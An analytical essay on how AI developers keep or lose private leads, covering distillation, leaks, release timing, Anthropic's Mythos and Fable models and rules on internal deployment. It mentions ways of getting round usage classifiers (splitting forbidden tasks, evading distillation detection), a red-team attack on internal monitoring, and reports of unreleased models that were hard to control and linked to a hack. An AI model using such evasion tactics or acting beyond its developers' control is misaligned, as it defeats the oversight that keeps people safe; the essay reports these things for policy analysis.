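Withholding a model stops rivals from distilling it directly, but they may still learn much the same things from another company's model. Within months, Z.ai reportedly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building attacks, although Z.ai could not simply have bought access to that model. The agencies allege that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public. Withholding Mythos Preview may have been less effective because OpenAI sold a model that was nearly as good.

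Even a limited release exposes the company's own model to imitation again. Selling answers avoids much of Arrow's disclosure paradox, but a rival that collects enough good answers can train its own model on them. The Shanghai team started with only about 5,000 answers. A few approved customers could generate that many in ordinary work, and a rival would need to reach only one of them to get the answers.

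Companies can make distillation harder without cutting customers off. The agencies recommend that companies look for unusual patterns of use, share intelligence with other companies and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm honest customers whom a company suspects by mistake.

If a company publishes only a proof from its unreleased model, rivals see the finished argument but not the model's failed attempts or how it chose what to try next. Distillers evidently value a model's written reasoning as well as its answers, since the agencies list extracting it among the more advanced tactics. A handful of proofs would therefore give rivals much less to train on than open access to the model would.

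Rivals might learn more from a developer's products. If the developer uses its unreleased model to train a smaller one and sells access to that, rivals can distil the smaller model. Each round of copying would probably lose some ability, but rivals would still learn something from the unreleased model without ever using it.

### Whether leaks speed up along with research

In 2019 Kokotajlo assumed that leaks and spying would speed up far less than research. If he is right, each leak helps a follower less than it used to, because the leader gets further ahead before the next one.

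Suppose a rival hires someone each year who knows everything about the leader's methods, and it learns nothing between hires. It is up to date just after each hire and a year behind just before the next, so on average it is six months behind, however fast the leader's research goes. If the leader doubles its pace, those six months contain twice as much research. Leaks at a steady rate would therefore stop the calendar lead from growing but let the capability lead grow in proportion to the leader's speed.

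Kokotajlo's assumption is most plausible for staff movement. People still need time to find a new job and explain what they know, even if AI does their research ten times as fast. Each person might also understand a smaller share of their employer's work if AI does more of it. But someone who leaves after a year of faster research has had more discoveries to learn about, so each departure could reveal more.

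The assumption looks weaker for theft, because hackers can use AI too. The Cipher Brief describes a test in which a model took more than 246 actions to break into a simulated copy of the network of Equifax, an American credit agency that hackers breached in 2017. Defenders can also use AI, so it is unclear whether thefts would become more frequent. Even if they didn't, a single theft of the latest weights would give the thief a model containing all the leader's progress up to that day, however fast the leader had been moving.

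The assumption fails for distillation. Distillers already use software to send millions of requests, so they can collect answers as fast as their budget and the need to avoid detection allow. But distillation is also the channel a developer can most easily restrict, by keeping its best model in-house. Its lead then depends mainly on its security and its staff's loyalty.

The lags between publicly released open-weight and closed models stayed roughly steady in 2026, while Anthropic's research sped up. The lags don't show whether followers kept pace by copying faster or by doing more research of their own with better tools.

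A better test would compare the date when one company first used a method in-house with the date when a rival first used it. Anthropic's research began to accelerate in late 2025. If the delay was about a year before then and is still about a year, copying has not sped up. If the delay has halved, copying and rediscovery together have roughly kept pace with the faster research.

No company can run this test alone, because it knows only its own dates. A trade-secret suit could force both sides to produce their records, but Lin dismissed xAI's case before it got that far. An outside evaluator with access to several developers could compare dates without publishing the methods. It would also have to distinguish copying from rediscovery. A method's arbitrary details would help, because two teams might independently find the same improvement but are unlikely to choose the same odd settings or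 make the same harmless mistake.

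## What makes a developer release a model or disclose that it exists

A developer can end its own private lead by releasing the model. Step 4 of the argument includes the claim that a developer has less reason to do this than a scientist has to publish a theory. Events in 2025 and 2026 support only part of that claim. AI companies held back their best models for months and used them in the meantime. But they also hurried to sell models of the same strength, and they often announced a model's abilities long before anyone else could use it.

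### What a rival's release does to a withheld model

A scientist who withholds a theory loses most of the credit if a rival publishes it first. A withheld model keeps more of its value when a rival releases an equally good one, because its owner can still use it to write code and run experiments as well as before.

The owner does lose most of its advantage, though. In the earlier example of exclusive uplift, its advantage was 25 per cent, and it falls to about 5 per cent if a new release raises the rival's uplift from 1.6 to 1.9.

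The model's market value also falls once a rival matches it. Suppose a model could earn $3 billion a month while nothing else on sale is as good, and $1 billion a month after a rival matches it. Keeping it in-house for two months costs $6 billion in lost revenue before the rival's release and $2 billion afterwards. The months before the rival's release are also when private use helps research most. A large lead therefore raises both the value of secrecy and the revenue lost to it, so a forecaster can't tell from the lead alone whether a company will release the model or keep it private.

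Most other pressures favour release. Sales pay for chips, which was the main point of Christiano's objection about trade. Investors want to see products, customers may leave for a rival's newer model, and researchers may prefer an employer they know is ahead. Apart from secrecy and safety, the main pressure against release is that researchers can't use the chips that are serving customers.

### Fifteen weeks from first use to general release

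In July 2025, one of OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to a later account by OpenAI. The company released GPT-5 early the next month, but not the olympiad model. The public therefore knew about the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models, at least in mathematics, almost as soon as OpenAI had the result. But outsiders can't measure how long the lead lasted without knowing when OpenAI first used the model internally.

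Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. Before that, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems.

Anthropic didn't fully control when outsiders learned of the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Fortune revealed its existence in March after a data leak. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic feared that attackers would use it. The company's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back.

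| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces it and names its first partners | 42 |
| 14 April | OpenAI announces GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders | 49 |
| About 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 98 |
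| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of similar strength, to the public | 105 |

Purely internal use of Mythos Preview lasted less than 42 days. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the restricted release, says that many partners had already used the model for several weeks. One partner was Google, which builds competing models and could legitimately use Mythos Preview to look for security flaws, but not to speed up its AI research.

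OpenAI responded a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes as a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI had started the access programme in February. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* linked the timing to Anthropic's announcement. That announcement may well have hurried OpenAI, but it probably didn't cause OpenAI to develop the model.

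GPT-5.5 was a more serious challenge. In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. OpenAI released it 58 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's staff must have had it earlier. So Anthropic probably led OpenAI in this skill by no more than about two months. Z.ai's open-weight model reportedly caught up at building attacks by September, six to seven months after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview.

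Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 in June because it was more confident in its safeguards. This fits the plan Anthropic described in April to try new safeguards on a weaker model and eventually offer models of this class to everyone.

Competition and money may have mattered as well. Once OpenAI was selling a model that was nearly as good at hacking, withholding Anthropic's model did less to protect the public. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal and would block some harmless requests, but accepted this to release the model sooner. A company that mainly wanted to keep the model for its own research would have had little reason to hurry.

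If step 4 is right, the wait before release should grow as models become more useful for research. OpenAI kept GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model fifteen weeks after it first used one, although that model was far more useful for research than GPT-4. These cases don't support the prediction, but two cases from different companies can't establish a trend, and Anthropic never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale.

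### Selling a model but not its help with AI research

Anthropic also sells Fable 5 while withholding some of what makes it useful to rivals. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests. Some look for work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. When they detect such a request in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Another classifier looks for attempts at distillation.

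At first, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at frontier AI development without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible.

If income were proportional to traffic, this restriction would cost a company $300,000 for every $1 billion of sales. In step 4, a developer can therefore sell a model and still keep some of its benefits private, by selling nearly all of its uses and withholding the few that would help competitors most.

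Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it did not want to speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* interpreted it as an attempt to stop rivals, especially in China, from using Claude to build competing models. Both explanations could be true, and the restriction protects Anthropic's lead either way.

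The classifiers probably don't protect much of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic designed them to leave most AI research alone, so a rival can still use Fable 5 for ordinary programming and data analysis. Anthropic found that AI sped up engineering more than research judgement, so the rival may get a good part of the benefit. It could also split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, or buy help from OpenAI.

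Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued for the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else would have access. Fortune (2026) quotes his reasoning: "By definition, this means the frontier doesn’t advance". That doesn't follow, because the leader could continue its research without the model, and a follower could use the model to overtake the leader. The rule would reduce the leader's advantage, but it would slow the frontier only if the leader's loss of speed mattered more than the followers' gain.

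### When a government delays a release

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all users. The government relaxed the controls about two and a half weeks later, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide, according to Fortune (2026).

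The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called this kind of intervention "hugely bearish" for investors. Investors may value an AI company less if it can't release its best products on time. They would presumably dislike a voluntary delay too, unless the company persuaded them that private use would earn more later.

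An order that blocks sales but lets the company's own staff use the model extends the period of private use, even if the company would rather sell. The June order was unusual because it also stopped some of the developer's own researchers from using the model.

### The debate about keeping models in-house

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to doubt whether their companies should release their next models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debate, who described models far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control in internal tests. People inside and outside the two companies were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought that training should stop.

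An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility also covered training and its own use of models, and that it might slow down even at a cost. It had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security, it said.

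Anthropic's point weakens the safety argument for keeping models internal. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals, but doesn't help if its own developer can't control it. Mills attributes some of the industry's most alarming incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A company that uses an unreleased model to build its successor also gives that model access to some of the company's most sensitive systems.

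A company may keep a model in-house for safety or for competitive advantage, and outsiders can't tell which from that decision alone. A company worried mainly about safety should also limit how its own researchers use the model, while a company protecting its lead would let them use it as much as possible. Figures on internal use would therefore be better evidence of a company's motives than its release dates.

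Some insiders favour a compromise in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders get products made with them. This would meet part of the trade objection, because a company could still earn money from science or business software. But customers would have to trust the company to choose which problems to use its best model on.

### Publishing results while the model stays private

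Companies already publish some results from their private models, much as Leeuwenhoek published his observations without sharing his best lenses. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model* reports that the third paragraph of the announcement credited the advances to an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. According to The Decoder, mathematicians had made no progress on any of the ten problems for at least a decade.

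Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The day before, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had published faster methods for two famous problems. One, called 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The other is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Many researchers had assumed that no substantially faster methods existed. Vassilevska Williams said that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

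Rivals learn from such results what is possible, as Hooke's circle did from Leeuwenhoek's letters. This is valuable if they are unsure whether an expensive approach to training will work.

Rivals may also learn how much the results cost to produce. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reported that the ten solutions together took about $2,000 of computing at the prices OpenAI charged for its Sol model. That is about $200 a problem, so a rival could conclude that the results came from a better model and not just from heavy spending on each answer. The figure excludes the cost of training Astra and might also exclude failed attempts.

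Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Judging by the October manuscripts, it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. A rival could try its own model on similar problems to estimate roughly how far behind it was.

But rivals get little to train on. OpenAI supplied a computer-checkable certificate and a walkthrough of the reasoning with each of its ten August results. Even 722 manuscripts, though, are far fewer than the roughly 5,000 answers in the Shanghai distillation. Readers of the 3SUM paper see even less of the model's reasoning because two people reworked the proof.

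Step 4 is therefore more convincing about models than about their results. If OpenAI keeps a proof secret, Anthropic may publish it first, and OpenAI loses the credit just as a scientist would. Publishing the proof earns OpenAI the credit without releasing the model, and it advertises the model to customers, investors and recruits. OpenAI had released Astra by October, so the August results also served as publicity for a coming product. A company that wants this kind of prestige will usually reveal that it has a strong unreleased model, even if it has good reason not to release it.

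### Laws that cover internal use

Some laws also require companies to disclose information about unreleased models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found gaps in all four measures it examined: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. federal bill introduced in 2025.

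| Law or bill | What officials learn about internal use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; serious incidents within 15 days | No independent check on the summaries |
| RAISE Act | The same quarterly summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours; a register of large developers | The register doesn't list their internal models |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general description of safety procedures; serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due when it goes on the market |
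| Federal bill of 2025 | Code, training data and weights on request | Officials must know whom to ask, and can block only external release |

Both state laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company has to judge for itself when an experiment has become regular use.

Internal models also change more often than public ones. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools throughout February. If the company decides each change is minor, it may not have to report any of them until the next quarterly summary. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in six weeks, so officials could easily have learned of it from the announcement before a quarterly report reached them.

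The European rules are harder to interpret. Kwon and Casper argue that most internal models would probably fall under the AI Act, because a developer that builds a model into a working system counts as having placed it on the market. But they say officials would not get the detailed report on an internal-only model, because developers must submit that report only when a model goes on the market. If the broad reading is right, the report should be due for these internal models too. Regulators or courts may have to settle this.

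These laws probably do little to shorten a private lead, because what companies report under them about internal use goes mostly to officials in confidence. A government could learn that a company had a much stronger model without the company's competitors learning anything about it.

Members of Congress have since proposed stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three of them, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn about a model long before its release. If approval were required only for release, a developer could keep using the model while it waited, as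 it could during a government-ordered delay.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more direct limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the wait had started when Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview, it would have ended between 25 April and 25 May, after GPT-5.5 came out.

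The effect of a wait on a company's lead depends on whether its rivals must wait too. Take the two firms on the same path, with the leader six months ahead and about to double its pace from 10 to 20 ideas a month. If both wait 90 days at the same point on that path, the leader stays six months ahead. If only the leader waits, it does three months of research at the old pace and produces 30 fewer ideas than it would have. That is a month and a half of work at the new pace, so its lead shrinks from six months to four and a half. A company would therefore have good reason to accept the wait only if it also applied to its rivals, including those abroad.

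### What companies could disclose, and what they would rather not

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) recommends that companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who supervises them. For example, a company would report how long its models work without human direction, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access to the models.

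The best argument for disclosure is that outsiders can find problems the developer missed. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses. Disclosure would also let governments prepare for what a model can do before its public release. AI Frontiers calls the time before public release an "adaptation buffer", and Anthropic tried to use it by giving security firms early access.

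Companies have reasonable grounds for confidentiality. Describing how they use a model could reveal their research methods, and details of its safeguards could help attackers bypass them. Charnock and colleagues are also concerned that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power to internal use, rivals might rush to do the same.

Their solution is to publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or auditors under confidentiality agreements. Companies could also delay some public disclosures, and report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. This should work for most of the list, although each extra person who sees a training method could take it to a rival. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer something in return, such as energy supplies or better security. Better security might persuade a company whose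 main worry is theft.

The case for secrecy is weakest for information about how capable an internal model is. OpenAI and Anthropic both published the loss figures for their own models in late 2026, where rivals could read them too, so they can hardly argue that a regulator shouldn't see a few test scores in confidence. They have a much stronger case for keeping training methods secret, because a competitor could use those directly.
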